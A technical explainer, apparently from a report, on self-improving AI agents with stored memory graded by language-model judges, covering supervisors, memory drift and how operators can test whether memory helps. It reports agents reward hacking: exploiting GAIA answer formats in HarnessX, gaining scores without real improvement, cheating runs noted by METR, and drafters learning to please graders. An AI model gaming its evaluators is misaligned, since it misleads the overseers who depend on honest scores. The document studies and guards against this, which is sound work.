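*ANCHOR* adds a second language model that supervises the agents as they improve. It reviews the tasks they set themselves, their reasoning, their outputs and the results of running their code. It points out problems without giving the answer, and the system adds a summary of its comments to the agents' instructions for the next step.

The researchers tested the supervisor on AZR and R-Zero, two systems in which models train on problems they generate. They then used Shao's test to measure how often each model resisted a misleading memory. In the table, "static prompt" means that the agents had fixed safety rules but no supervisor.

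| Model | Before self-training | After self-training | With static prompt | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AZR-Coder-3B | 53.7% | 58.5% | 56.1% | 58.5% |
| AZR-7B | 56.1% | 36.6% | 41.5% | 46.3% |
| AZR-Coder-7B | 58.5% | 53.7% | 58.5% | 61.0% |
| AZR-Coder-14B | 73.2% | 65.9% | 68.3% | 70.7% |
| R-Zero-4B | 56.1% | 29.3% | 39.0% | 53.7% |
| R-Zero-8B | 61.0% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 73.2% |

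R-Zero-8B made the largest gain and ended up more resistant than before self-training. AZR-Coder-3B gained nothing over ordinary self-training. The percentages are consistent with a test of 41 cases, so R-Zero-8B's improvement is about 16 cases and AZR-Coder-14B's is two. The supervisor had little effect on coding and maths, where score changes ranged from a 1.8-point drop to a 1.9-point gain.

These systems change the model's weights, so the results may not carry over to agents that learn only through stored text. The supervisor's instructions also include warnings about "unnecessary freebies" and excessive apologies, with an unrequested refund as an example. Shao's test includes this kind of behaviour, so the instructions already described the sort of mistake the supervisor had to catch. The supervisor might do less well with a form of gaming that its instructions don't describe.

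The supervisor was most useful when it could see whether the agents' code had worked. Removing its comments on those results lowered performance by an average of 14.3% across five measures, while removing its comments on the outputs lowered it by only 1.7%. A supervisor for the copper crew would have no such results to work from, and as a language-model judge it would have its own biases. Using a stronger model as supervisor usually helped a little, but with one of them, R-Zero-8B's resistance was 70.7%, slightly lower than with the default.

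### HarnessX: finding a gamed improvement after the fact

Agents can also game an automatic test used in place of the judge. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study by Bingchen Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI, in which agents repeatedly revised code to improve a measured score. In 73.8% of attempts to speed up code for graphics processors, and 46.8% of attempts at algorithm problems, the score improved but performance on the real task didn't. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in June 2026 that its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability depended greatly on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated.

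*HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detected reward hacking in one of its own improvements. A harness is everything around an agent's model, including its prompts, tools and memory. After each round of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 reads the trajectories and edits the harness. A critic that runs on the same model checks the edits for reward hacking, and automatic checks reject any edit that breaks a task the agent had already solved.

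In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 103 research questions from GAIA, a benchmark that compares each answer with an exact answer key. In round 10, the system adopted a new search tool and changed the prompt and settings. The score rose from 74.8% to 79.6%, a gain of five questions. In round 11, the system examined the trajectories and found that the tool had really helped with most of the newly solved questions. On the others, the agent had exploited patterns in the format of the accepted answers without finding the information. In round 12, the system restricted the tool to questions where a second search could confirm the result.

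The score alone couldn't have revealed the problem, because a real improvement would also have raised it. A copper crew that stores only grades and suggestions would have no trajectories to go back to. But the critic had initially let the edit through, and the problem was discovered a round later. The paper's best reported score for this experiment, 83.5%, comes from round 11, before the restriction, so it may include some gamed answers.

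The researchers measured every gain on the same tasks that the system used to improve itself. An edit that exploited the benchmark would therefore look as good in the results as one that made the agent better at research. The automatic checks also assessed each edit separately, so they missed damage that built up over several edits.

Wahi relies on a stricter separation of roles. One model diagnoses failures, another drafts changes to the prompt, and a third grades the drafts. None of them can run tests or apply a change. Automatic checks reject any draft that, for instance, adds too many examples or tells the agent to read files, and the grading model can't overrule these checks. In about 50 rounds of changes, the checks blocked or reversed 13, six of them because the pass rate had dropped.

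For explanations and other free-form work, however, the pass rate comes from a judge. A preamble full of terms that the judge scores highly would raise the pass rate, so stopping such a change would probably depend on the model that grades the drafts. When that model rejects a draft, the drafting model stores the objection and tries again, up to three times. Wahi acknowledges that the drafting model may learn to satisfy the grader instead of fixing the prompt.

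## How do stored lessons go wrong over time?

A memory can get worse even if no lesson in it games the rubric. Drift is the gradual departure of stored lessons from what is true or useful, and it takes four main forms:

- False lessons produce more false lessons. The copper writer copies last week's wrong claim about stocks, the judge passes the brief, and that brief becomes an example for the next one.
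- True lessons become outdated. The researcher has learned where the metals exchange publishes its stock figures, and then the exchange redesigns its website.
- Agents apply rules too widely. Advice to open with the largest price move suits most weeks, but not the week when a strike closes a major mine.
- Detail disappears when a model rewrites the store. "If a table covers several dates, take the figure for the latest date" becomes "use up-to-date figures", and the researcher misreads the table again.

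Attackers can also plant false lessons in a memory deliberately, but drift needs no attacker.

### How one error becomes many

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied what happens when agents reuse their own past work. One agent wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one predicted the path of a self-driving car, and one identified attacks on networks of connected devices. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini. The memory held earlier tasks and what the agent had done in each, and the tasks most similar to the current one went into the prompt as examples, along with what the agent had done.

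The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. The researchers call this experience-following. It helps when the stored output was right, but when the output was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error. If the system then stores the new run, the memory holds two copies of the error.

The team compared four policies for adding to the memory. All of them started from the same 100 or 180 correct examples.

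| What the memory added | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a language-model judge passed | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every run made two of the agents perform worse than storing nothing new. Storing only the runs the judge selected nearly doubled the score on hospital records, but the driving agent would have done better with just its original 180 examples.

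To find out whether the stored errors caused the damage, Xiong's team repeated the driving test with one change. The agent retrieved the same examples, but each now showed the correct path instead of the one the agent had predicted. Scores rose immediately. If the memory accepted every run or relied on the judge, the gap between the original and corrected versions widened over time. With the check against correct answers, the original version started behind the corrected one but caught up after about 2,000 runs.

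A system can store a bad lesson even from a correct answer. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find code repositories with more than 100 stars to which a user had contributed. There were none, so the right answer was "N/A". The system stored advice to answer "N/A" if no repository exceeded the threshold. Agents on three similar tasks retrieved this advice and answered "N/A" although suitable repositories existed, and all 24 attempts failed.

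In a later version of the system, the stored lesson was to sort the repositories by stars and check the counts. All 24 attempts at the same three tasks then succeeded. By then, the system no longer learned from lucky successes, and the model that writes lessons no longer saw the reference answer. Either change could have fixed the problem.

WebArena's official checks accepted 7,937 runs in the team's records, but Hippo's judge classed 412 of them (5%) as right for the wrong reasons. In 192 of those 412, the expected answer contained "N/A" and the agent had given no answer. So a memory system can store lessons from a bad run even when success is decided by the benchmark's own checks.

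### A simple model of the spread

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. After each round of tasks, the system replaces its whole store with one lesson from every run that the judge passed. Lessons from successful runs are true and lessons from failed runs are false. The judge passes 90% of successes and 30% of failures. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the share of false lessons in the next store is

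e_next = 0.3(1 − p) / (0.9p + 0.3(1 − p))

This is the earlier formula for the share of failures among passed runs, but now the result affects p in the next round.

Suppose agents succeed 40% of the time without memory. In the first case, true lessons make no difference and false ones lower the success rate, so that p = 0.4 − 0.3e, where p is the success rate and e is the share of stored lessons that are false. If the first store has no false lessons, agents succeed 40% of the time, and a third of the lessons in the next store are false. Success then falls to 30%, which makes 44% of the following store false, and success falls again to 27%. The rates settle with half the lessons false and agents succeeding 25% of the time.

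A memory can withstand this if its true lessons also help. With p = 0.6 − 0.5e, storing only true lessons raises success to 60%, and storing only false ones lowers it to 10%. Success now settles near 46%, with 28% of the lessons false. That is six points better than having no memory and 14 points worse than having one with only true lessons. A developer who saw only the six-point gain might not suspect that more than a quarter of the lessons were false. If the judge passed only 10% of failures, success would settle at about 56%.

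On harder tasks, the same process can make memory harmful. Suppose agents succeed 20% of the time without memory, 40% with a store of true lessons, and never with a store of false ones. With the original judge, three-quarters of the lessons end up false and the success rate settles at 10%, half of what it would be without memory.

A store that kept its old lessons would move towards the same levels more slowly. The model's least realistic assumption is that failed runs produce only false lessons, but ReasoningBank extracts useful advice from some runs that it has labelled as failures. In practice, agents also retrieve some lessons more often than others, so one false lesson that they retrieve often can matter more than ten that they never see.

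### When should a lesson expire?

CrewAI's ranking uses a lesson's age, but age doesn't show whether the lesson is out of date. A note about a website's layout could be wrong next week.

Xiong and colleagues tested two other rules for removing records. One deletes records that agents have rarely retrieved during a recent period. In the memories filled by the judge, this removed between 63% and 85% of the records and lowered scores by only about one point. The rule shrinks the store without checking records for errors. The copper crew might need its advice about annual reports only once a year, and the rule would delete that advice before the crew needed it again.

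The other rule deletes a record if agents have retrieved it more than a set number of times and the average result of those runs is too low. How well this works depends on who scores the runs:

| Who scored the runs | Deletion of low-scoring records | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check against the correct answer | Off | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Check against the correct answer | On | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
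| Language-model judge | Off | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Language-model judge | On | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |

Deletion helped all three agents when the scores were accurate, but the network agent lost more than seven points when deletion relied on the judge's scores. The researchers explain that the judge had little knowledge of these tasks and sometimes caused the system to remove good examples. Deletion therefore can't reliably correct a self-judged memory, because the judge that let a bad record in also decides whether it stays.

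The deleted records were often poor guides because the stored task resembled the new one but the right output was quite different. Xiong's team calls this misaligned experience replay, a term that also covers outdated records. To imitate changing conditions, the team sorted the hospital and driving tasks into three groups and presented one group after another. Performance stayed close to the level without this change. But the test only altered which kinds of task arrived. Unlike the change to the invoice limit in *TRACE*, it made no right answer wrong, so we can infer little from it about how quickly a memory would recover when right answers become wrong.

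An average over a record's whole history would probably respond slowly when a lesson stops working. With a cut-off of 50%, a lesson that had worked for 20 weekly copper briefs would have to fail 20 times before the system deleted it, almost five months after the exchange redesigned its site. MemRL's value, which gives the latest result a weight of 30%, would drop below zero after two failures, but this quicker method can also demote a good lesson after two unlucky runs.

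### Rules that spread beyond their purpose

A true lesson can still do harm outside the task it came from. In BenchTrace, lessons from one text adventure lowered agents' scores in another. In Shao's experiments, a coding agent refused fewer harmful requests when it had stored strategies for fixing software.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, collected 355 cases in which an agent using memory failed a task that it had solved three times out of three without memory. The cases came from five memory systems, including their own. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one to find where they diverged, and traced 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. In 20% of all cases the item was wrong, in 12% it was valid but didn't apply to the task, and in 13% the agent misused it. In the remaining 8% the agent had overlooked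 a better item. The percentages are rough because they depend on a model's interpretations and agents sometimes fail for no clear reason.

ExpeL's list of rules for ALFWorld wrongly said that the task of examining an object under a lamp is finished once the object is beside the lit lamp. The run that produced the rule contradicted it, but the agent had only the rule, not the run, and failed a task it could already do.

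Merging lessons can produce rules that are too broad. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that models often combined experience from different kinds of task and dropped the conditions under which each lesson applied. In ALFWorld, general advice about picking up an object and putting it somewhere misled agents on tasks where they had to clean the object first.

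The researchers also tested an agent on 15 kinds of task in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. One memory merged the lessons from all the tasks so far, and the other covered only the current task. The merged memory accumulated overgeneralised lessons about five times as fast as the single-task memory, according to a language model that labelled the entries. Writing lessons separately for each type of task also gave better results than writing them from a mixed pool. These findings are another reason for a pipeline to keep new lessons private at first.

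A single entry can noticeably lower an agent's success rate. A memory for WebShop, the simulated store, contained a workflow that led the agent to keep clicking "Next" through pages of products when it should have clicked "Buy Now". Removing that workflow raised the success rate.

### What rewriting destroys

Many systems, including CrewAI's current memory, consolidate what they store. Each rewrite can lose information, and the next one starts from what is left.

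Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested this with ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles without memory. It then built a memory from the same puzzles and their correct solutions, updating the memory after each puzzle. After ten rounds of updates, it solved only 54% of the puzzles when using the memory, according to the paper's main text (the abstract gives 54% as the failure rate). When the model instead wrote its memory from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one, even after 50 rounds. Since the puzzles and solutions were the same, the piecemeal updates must have caused the loss.

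In a larger test, the researchers ran the process ten times on 33 puzzles. The average success rate was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. They had chosen puzzles that the model could solve without memory, which favours the no-memory result but can't explain the 17-point fall between the first round and the tenth.

Stronger models didn't avoid the problem. The team let four of them inspect, revise and delete entries in their own memories as they worked through a stream of puzzles:

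| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The best score is the highest of several measurements, so part of the decline is probably due to luck. Claude Sonnet 5 also finished eight points above its score without memory. But the other three had lost all their gains by the end, and two finished ten points below their scores without memory.

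To see which part of the update does the damage, the team removed parts of it one at a time. GPT-5.4 had the following scores after 400 steps:

| How the memory changed after each new puzzle | Score |
|---|---|
| The model could rewrite old lessons | 43.2% |
| It could only add lessons, but could read the old ones | 50.0% |
| It could add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| It could only add lessons and couldn't read the old ones | 70.0% |
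| The system kept the original puzzles and solutions, with no lessons | 76.6% |

The paper's figures don't clearly support its claim that rewriting old entries is the most damaging single step. Banning rewrites while leaving the old lessons visible raised the score by about seven points, and hiding the old lessons as well added another 20. The model seems to have repeated the mistakes in earlier lessons when it wrote new ones, much as Xiong's agents repeated the errors in their examples. Letting the model delete entries helped, so removing bad lessons may be safer than trying to improve them.

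Qizheng Zhang and colleagues described how a memory can collapse when it is repeatedly rewritten in their 2025 work on ACE, or Agentic Context Engineering. ACE makes small edits to a collection of entries, so a single bad update can't replace everything the system has learned, but small errors can still accumulate. In Zhang and Lin's comparison, each of the seven memory systems, including ACE, declined from its best score in at least one setting.

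The comparison also tested ACE against putting records of past runs in the prompt. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini scored 54% without memory, 79% with ACE and 90% with all the records. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 79%, 73% and 92% under the same three conditions. The results were more mixed on AppWorld, where Claude Haiku scored 74% with ACE and no more than 70% with any selection of records.

These results are a good reason to keep the original runs after extracting lessons from them, but they don't show that a self-judged system should use the runs as its only memory. The ALFWorld records came from expert demonstrations, whereas a store filled by a judge would include failed runs, and Xiong's experiments show that agents readily copy those. Full records also take up far more of the prompt than lessons do, and the collection grows with every task.

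### Hippo: replacing lessons without editing them

If rewriting is risky, a system could add each new lesson and leave the old ones alone, as ReasoningBank does. Song and colleagues tested ReasoningBank and AWM on a series of programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified and the related SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol learned from 400 tasks. At intervals, the researchers retested it on the first 50 tasks and also tested it on 50 it had never seen.

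ReasoningBank and AWM both helped at first, but by the end the agent did worse with either memory than with none. The better of the two scored 62% on the old tasks and 60% on the new ones. By then, ReasoningBank had 665 entries and AWM had 270. The researchers suggest that new entries crowded out useful old ones during retrieval and that agents kept retrieving misleading advice, but they didn't test these explanations separately.

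Hippo, their own system, scored 86% on the old tasks and 82% on the new ones with only 83 entries. It updates its memory as follows:

1. The agent attempts the same task eight times with the same retrieved lessons.
2. A judge looks for attempts that failed or that succeeded for the wrong reasons, and a model writes a reflection on each.
3. A model compares all eight attempts and writes one lesson, including when it applies. If every attempt was sound, the memory doesn't change.
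4. The system finds similar lessons in the store. A model discards the new lesson if it is a duplicate. If it conflicts with an old one, the model adds a replacement that states when each piece of advice applies, and deletes the old entry.

The comparison in step 3 helps distinguish a bad plan from a good plan that the agent carried out badly. In step 4, the system never edits the entries it keeps, so a lesson can't lose its conditions through repeated small changes.

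A version of Hippo that only added lessons scored 72% on the old tasks and 66% on the new ones. The full version, which also replaces and deletes lessons, scored 14 to 16 points higher, or seven to eight more tasks in each set of 50. All the methods ran the tasks in the same order, and another order might give a different gap.

On WebArena, comparing attempts raised scores more than replacing and deleting old lessons did. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 64.2% of tasks without memory. Storing a separate summary of each attempt lowered this to 61.3%, while storing lessons drawn from a comparison of all eight attempts raised it to 70.1%. Replacing and deleting old lessons raised it further, to 72.9%. When the model could also edit and merge old entries, the score fell to 54.6%, almost ten points below the score without memory. This agrees with what Zhang and Lin's team found on puzzles with different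 models.

On WebArena, Hippo's judge had the official results and reference answers, so those figures don't show how well a self-judged version would do. On SWE-bench Verified, the judge had neither, so it read the agent's work and estimated whether the fix was correct. Hippo still raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the benchmark's own tests from 81.5% to 88.5%, which is some of the better recent evidence for self-judged memory. But the same model did the work, judged it and wrote the lessons, and Song and colleagues warn that a shared blind spot could let an incorrect lesson persist.

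The eight attempts are also expensive. They cost $1.93 per WebArena task without memory and $2.17 with Hippo, so a developer who normally runs each task once would pay several times as much. Hippo, like BEAM, doesn't suit pipelines that can't safely repeat their work.

### When the lesson is there but the agent doesn't use it

A store of lessons can also grow without changing what the agent does. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) compared people with four self-improving agent systems, including ReasoningBank, on three games. In one of them, CircleCat, the player places walls on a board to stop a cat from reaching the edge. Beginners tend to block the cells next to the cat, but closing off exits further away before the cat gets near them usually works better.

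A system called CEL revised its written strategy after every game of trying to trap a cat. Before game 50, the strategy already advised sealing gaps shared by several escape routes. The agent still waited until the cat was one step from the top edge, blocked one exit and lost. CEL's revision then lengthened the strategy from 18,962 to 20,965 (probably characters). In game 51, the cat approached the same edge, the agent again blocked one of two open exits too late, and the cat escaped through the other. The strategy grew to 21,670.

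This differs somewhat from drift because the advice was sound and still in the text. The researchers think the agent failed to turn a general principle into a rule it could apply in time, such as closing the shared exits as soon as the cat enters the upper part of the board. They didn't test whether a shorter rule would have worked, and two consecutive games are only anecdotal evidence. But none of the four systems improved steadily over 128 games. Their play sometimes got better for a while, then returned to its earlier level. Most of the human players made lasting improvements in the quality of their moves after only a few games, although they rarely won more often.

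An operator therefore cannot use the length of the memory to measure learning. If the copper crew's store contains five versions of the advice to give a date for every figure, the writer may be ignoring all of them.

### WikiTrace: lessons with links to the evidence

Lee and colleagues instead propose letting the agent check a lesson before following it. Their system, WikiTrace, keeps three linked layers. The top layer contains short lessons, each with a note on when it applies and whether the run it came from succeeded. Each lesson links to a summary of why the run succeeded or failed, and to the complete trajectory.

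The agent starts each task with all the lessons in its prompt, each linked to the run it came from. It is told to open that run when a lesson lacks necessary detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, and to look again whenever an action fails. In one Minecraft crafting task, a lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent opened the successful run, saw that the procedure worked and completed the task. An agent with the same lessons but no links followed the wrong lesson and failed.

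The tests used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and covered household chores, science experiments, crafting, customer service and everyday apps. The average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links.

They also counted how often agents with memory failed tasks that the agent usually solved without it. The failure rate was 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the links. It was 9.7% when they reran the agent without memory, because agents don't always succeed twice. So a few such failures don't prove that a memory is harmful, and an operator needs to know how much the results vary without it.

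Lee and colleagues credit the improvement to the evidence behind the links, which probably explains part of it. Agents did especially well compared with the lessons-only version when they opened a source after something had gone wrong. But in the text-based environments they also did better when they opened no sources, and they reported using fewer lessons. The instruction to question the lessons may have made them more selective even when they didn't check anything. Adding the links raised the price per task only slightly, to about 1.17 times that of the lessons alone.

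WikiTrace built its memory once, from runs that the benchmarks had marked as successes or failures, and never updated it. The experiment therefore shows that links help agents handle wrong lessons, but not that they keep a memory from getting worse over months. The prompt would also become too long if the system kept adding lessons and showing all of them.

Links to old runs are least likely to help with outdated lessons. If the copper researcher uses an old trajectory to check a lesson about where to find the exchange's stock table, the trajectory will show that the lesson was right at the time. The researcher can only discover that the lesson is outdated by visiting the exchange's current website.

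## How can an operator tell whether the memory helps?

Suppose the copper crew's judge gave its briefs an average of 6 out of 10 in January and 8 in April. The memory may have improved the briefs, but the judge may also have become more lenient, April's news may have been easier to summarise, or the writer may have started using phrases that the judge scores highly. Any of these would raise the score, so the operator needs evidence from outside the loop.

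A judge can become more lenient even if nobody changes the rubric, because companies update their models. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 scored them about 0.3 standard deviations higher than Qwen 3.5. The new version of Mistral-Small gave a single score to 93% of the proposals, although it still wrote a different justification for each. Switching to it would have replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, so a memory that stored only the best-rated work would have held quite different examples. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, compared five pairs of model versions and found that severity shifted in every pair, but in no consistent direction.

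### A controlled test

A test that separates the four explanations has these steps:

1. Assign each run at random to have the memory on or off. Both groups then get a similar mix of easy and hard tasks, so easier tasks are unlikely to explain a large difference between them.
2. Measure outcomes with a check whose results never reach the memory. It could be a software test, a database lookup, or a person who doesn't know which group a run came from. The agents can't learn to please a check if they get no feedback from it.
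3. Keep a fixed set of tasks aside. The memory never learns from them, and the operator reruns them with the memory on and off whenever the store has changed a lot.
4. Freeze the judge's model version, prompt and rubric until the test is over. Otherwise the judge may start storing different lessons halfway through.

The operator also has to decide whether the store may change during the test. If it changes, the result averages over many versions of the memory. Freezing the store gives a clearer result for one version.

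The best published example of the first two steps comes from GitHub (2026), whose coding assistant Copilot stores facts about each code repository. GitHub ran A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests (proposed code changes) with memory and 83% without. A lenient judge couldn't have inflated these merge rates, because developers decided what to merge. Positive feedback on Copilot's code reviews rose from 75% to 77% with memory.

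GitHub reports p-values below 0.00001 but doesn't give the sample sizes or say whether it assigned users, repositories or single tasks to each group. With two equal groups, an ordinary comparison of pull requests would need roughly 900 in each group to reach that level, and one of review comments would need roughly 18,000 in each. The gains may not carry over to advice that a judge suggested, because Copilot's memories are facts with links to lines of code, and the agent is told to check those lines before relying on a memory.

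Good evidence supports the third step, keeping tasks aside. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, tested six ways of writing skills, which are instructions or code that an agent loads before a task. Of 36 finished skills, 21 raised scores on the tasks used to write them. On new tasks of the same kind, five of the 21 kept the whole gain, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. With ten of the 36 skills, the agent scored lower than an agent with no skill. One edit changed "create a summary file when one is required" to "always create one", which raised the training score by 5 points and lowered the test score by 5. Each test set had only 17 to 40 tasks, so some of these differences amount to one or two tasks.

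A test of one store can't show whether the method that built it works in general. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran two memory systems, ReasoningBank and AWM, three times on each of 12 groups of web tasks. The agents learned from the true results, so judge errors didn't affect the outcome. Adding memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On WebArena, ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points above the no-memory baseline with the tasks in their usual order, which starts with easier ones, but 4.5 points below it when the tasks were shuffled. Testing the current store is enough for an operator who only wants to know whether it helps, but someone choosing between memory systems should build several stores with each, from tasks in different orders.

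If the memory makes no difference, a third group of runs, with the decisive facts written into the prompt, can help explain why. *Magnolia* (2026), which describes an agent framework for computational chemistry, replayed tasks with memory on, with memory off, and with the facts in the prompt. On one task, two runs of a DeepSeek model without memory passed 1 and 4 of 10 checks, while all four runs with memory passed all 10. Agents given the facts in the prompt also did well, so the runs without memory had failed for lack of knowledge. If agents had failed even with the facts, better retrieval wouldn't have helped. The paper calls these replays case studies because they cover only four tasks, with a handful of runs each.

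### How many runs does the test need?

Let p₁ be the success rate without memory and p₂ the rate with it. The number of runs needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the memory has no effect. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a rise from 40% to 50%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385. A slightly more exact version gives 388, so the operator needs about 390 runs in each group.

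Smaller gains take far more runs to detect. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% takes about 1,530 runs in each group, while a rise from 40% to 60% takes fewer than 100. A pipeline that runs 20 times a day could complete the 780 runs needed to detect a 10-point gain in 39 days, but the copper crew, which runs weekly, would need 15 years.

The copper crew would do better to replay old tasks, running each one with and without the memory, so that differences in difficulty between tasks don't affect the comparison. Suppose the memory fixes 17.5% of tasks and breaks 7.5%, a net gain of 10 points. About 195 tasks, or 390 runs, would then be enough to detect the gain. Some tasks will change result by luck, as about 19% did between identical runs in IBM's study, so a few repaired tasks are weak evidence that the memory helps. The old tasks also have to be ones the memory hasn't learned from.

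*Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026), a study of financial agents, shows how precise a large paired comparison can be. With 5,280 evaluations per condition, skills the agents had written themselves raised the average score by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.011. An operator who got this result could be fairly confident that the self-written skills did little to improve scores.

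A small test that finds no effect is much less informative. With 50 runs in each group, a real rise from 40% to 50% would reach significance only about one time in six. The memory may also not be working at all. Jayaram and colleagues found no significant effect in a 50-task trial of IBM's assistant, then discovered that a bug had stopped the memory from saving anything. Before starting a test, the operator should check that the memory store is growing and that its lessons appear in the prompts.

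The operator should also fix the number of runs in advance. Checking the results every day and stopping at the first significant difference produces many false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a common way of monitoring judges, which is to repeat a 5% significance test after every new observation. This method raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulated streams in which nothing had changed. Statistical methods designed for repeated checks avoid this problem.

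### Auditing the judge

If no test or database can establish the outcome, the operator can have people label a random sample of runs and use the labels to estimate the judge's errors. The sample should include both passes and failures, and the labellers shouldn't see the judge's verdict, since a confident explanation can sway them.

Suppose people label 100 randomly chosen runs that the judge passed and find that 33 actually failed. The standard error is √(0.33 × 0.67 / 100), or 4.7 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 24% to 42%. That interval is narrow enough to show that the judge passes a lot of bad work, but too wide to show whether a new rubric has cut false passes by five points. Halving the margin would take about 400 labels.

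The sample of failures shows how much good work the judge rejects. Say the judge passes 54% of all runs, 33% of its passes are false, and 9% of the runs it fails were really successes. The true success rate is then about

0.54 × 0.67 + 0.46 × 0.09 = 0.40

So the operator's dashboard shows 54% when the agents succeed 40% of the time. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects judge scores with human labels in a similar way. It recommends an interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the labelled sample and the test.

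In a memory test, the judge needs a separate audit for the runs with memory and the runs without it. Suppose 40% of runs succeed in both groups, and the judge passes 90% of successes. It passes 30% of failures without memory but 45% with memory, because the writer sounds more confident. The judge's pass rate then rises from 54% to 63%, although the work is no better. If the operator corrects both figures with the error rates from the group without memory, the estimated success rate rises from 40% to 55%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing a correction this way without evidence that the judge makes similar errors in both groups.

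Such evidence takes a lot of labelling. In the example, the share of false passes rises from 33% to 43%, and the operator would need around 400 labelled passes in each group to detect the change reliably. If people have to label that many passes, they might as well decide the test's outcomes themselves instead of using the judge.

After the audit, the operator can have the judge rescore the labelled runs from time to time. Changes to the pipeline can't affect those old runs, so if their scores shift by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed. Li used this method to monitor a judge whose provider could replace the model without notice. It detected a real model change in all 60 trials. When Li instead gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 trials and to the system being judged in the other 10. The monitoring cost about 64%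 as much as having the expensive judge score everything.

Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls before an operator adopts a new judge. If all the scores have moved up or down together, the operator can adjust for it. If their order has changed, the operator needs to rescore old runs. If nearly everything gets the same score, the operator shouldn't use the new judge. The researchers set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, although the check gave the expected diagnosis for two later pairs of models.

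### Testing a single lesson

A memory can help on average and still contain harmful lessons. The operator can test a single lesson much as BEAM does, by running suitable old tasks with and without it. Replacing the lesson with an irrelevant note is slightly better than removing it, because the prompt stays about the same length.

Kazuki Nakayashiki used such a note in *Lessons from Luck*, which tested whether models draw bad lessons from bad luck. In each of 256 invented tasks, an agent had two tools and a log showing that one was clearly more reliable. A scripted run used the better tool but failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model chose a tool for the next run. On average, the 11 models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson and 0.4% with an irrelevant note, although they had the log in both cases. The study cost $543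 for about 90,000 choices and the lessons behind them. Testing a real pipeline would cost more, because each choice here only required naming a tool.

Reading a lesson is cheaper than testing it, but doesn't reliably show what it will do. Piao and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol predict the effects of 45 single edits to skills. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.39 with the real effects on spreadsheet tasks and about zero on biomedical ones. It was much better at comparing finished skills, where its preference matched the test results in 86% of pairs. In their own system, Piao and colleagues therefore run each edit on a set of validation tasks and keep it only if

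repaired tasks − 2 × broken tasks > 0

An edit that fixes five tasks is kept if it breaks two others but removed if it breaks three. A difference of one task can be due to chance, so an operator should repeat the runs before deleting an important lesson.

Some systems test a memory before storing it. *COUNTERMEM* tries a correction from the same starting point as the original mistake and saves it only if the result improves. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's responses with and without a proposed memory on three invented requests: one where the memory should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where using it would be risky. ConMem made the right storage decision in 75% of cases, but storing every memory in its benchmark would have been right in 72%. The memories were also about users' preferences, and language models assessed the responses.

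In a busy pipeline, the operator could also withhold each lesson at random from 10% of the runs that would otherwise receive it. This is sound experimental practice, but none of these studies tried it on a self-judged memory. After 1,000 such runs, 100 without the lesson and 900 with it, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more. Testing many lessons also creates false alarms, because about five of every 100 useless lessons will look significantly helpful or harmful at the 5% level. It makes sense to start with the lessons that agents use most.

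### What to record with each lesson

An operator can't replay the source of a lesson, or find the work it affected, without a record like this one from the copper crew:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Lesson | Give the period for every price change. |
| Source run | Copper brief of 5 January, with its full trajectory |
| Judge | Model version, prompt version, rubric version and score |
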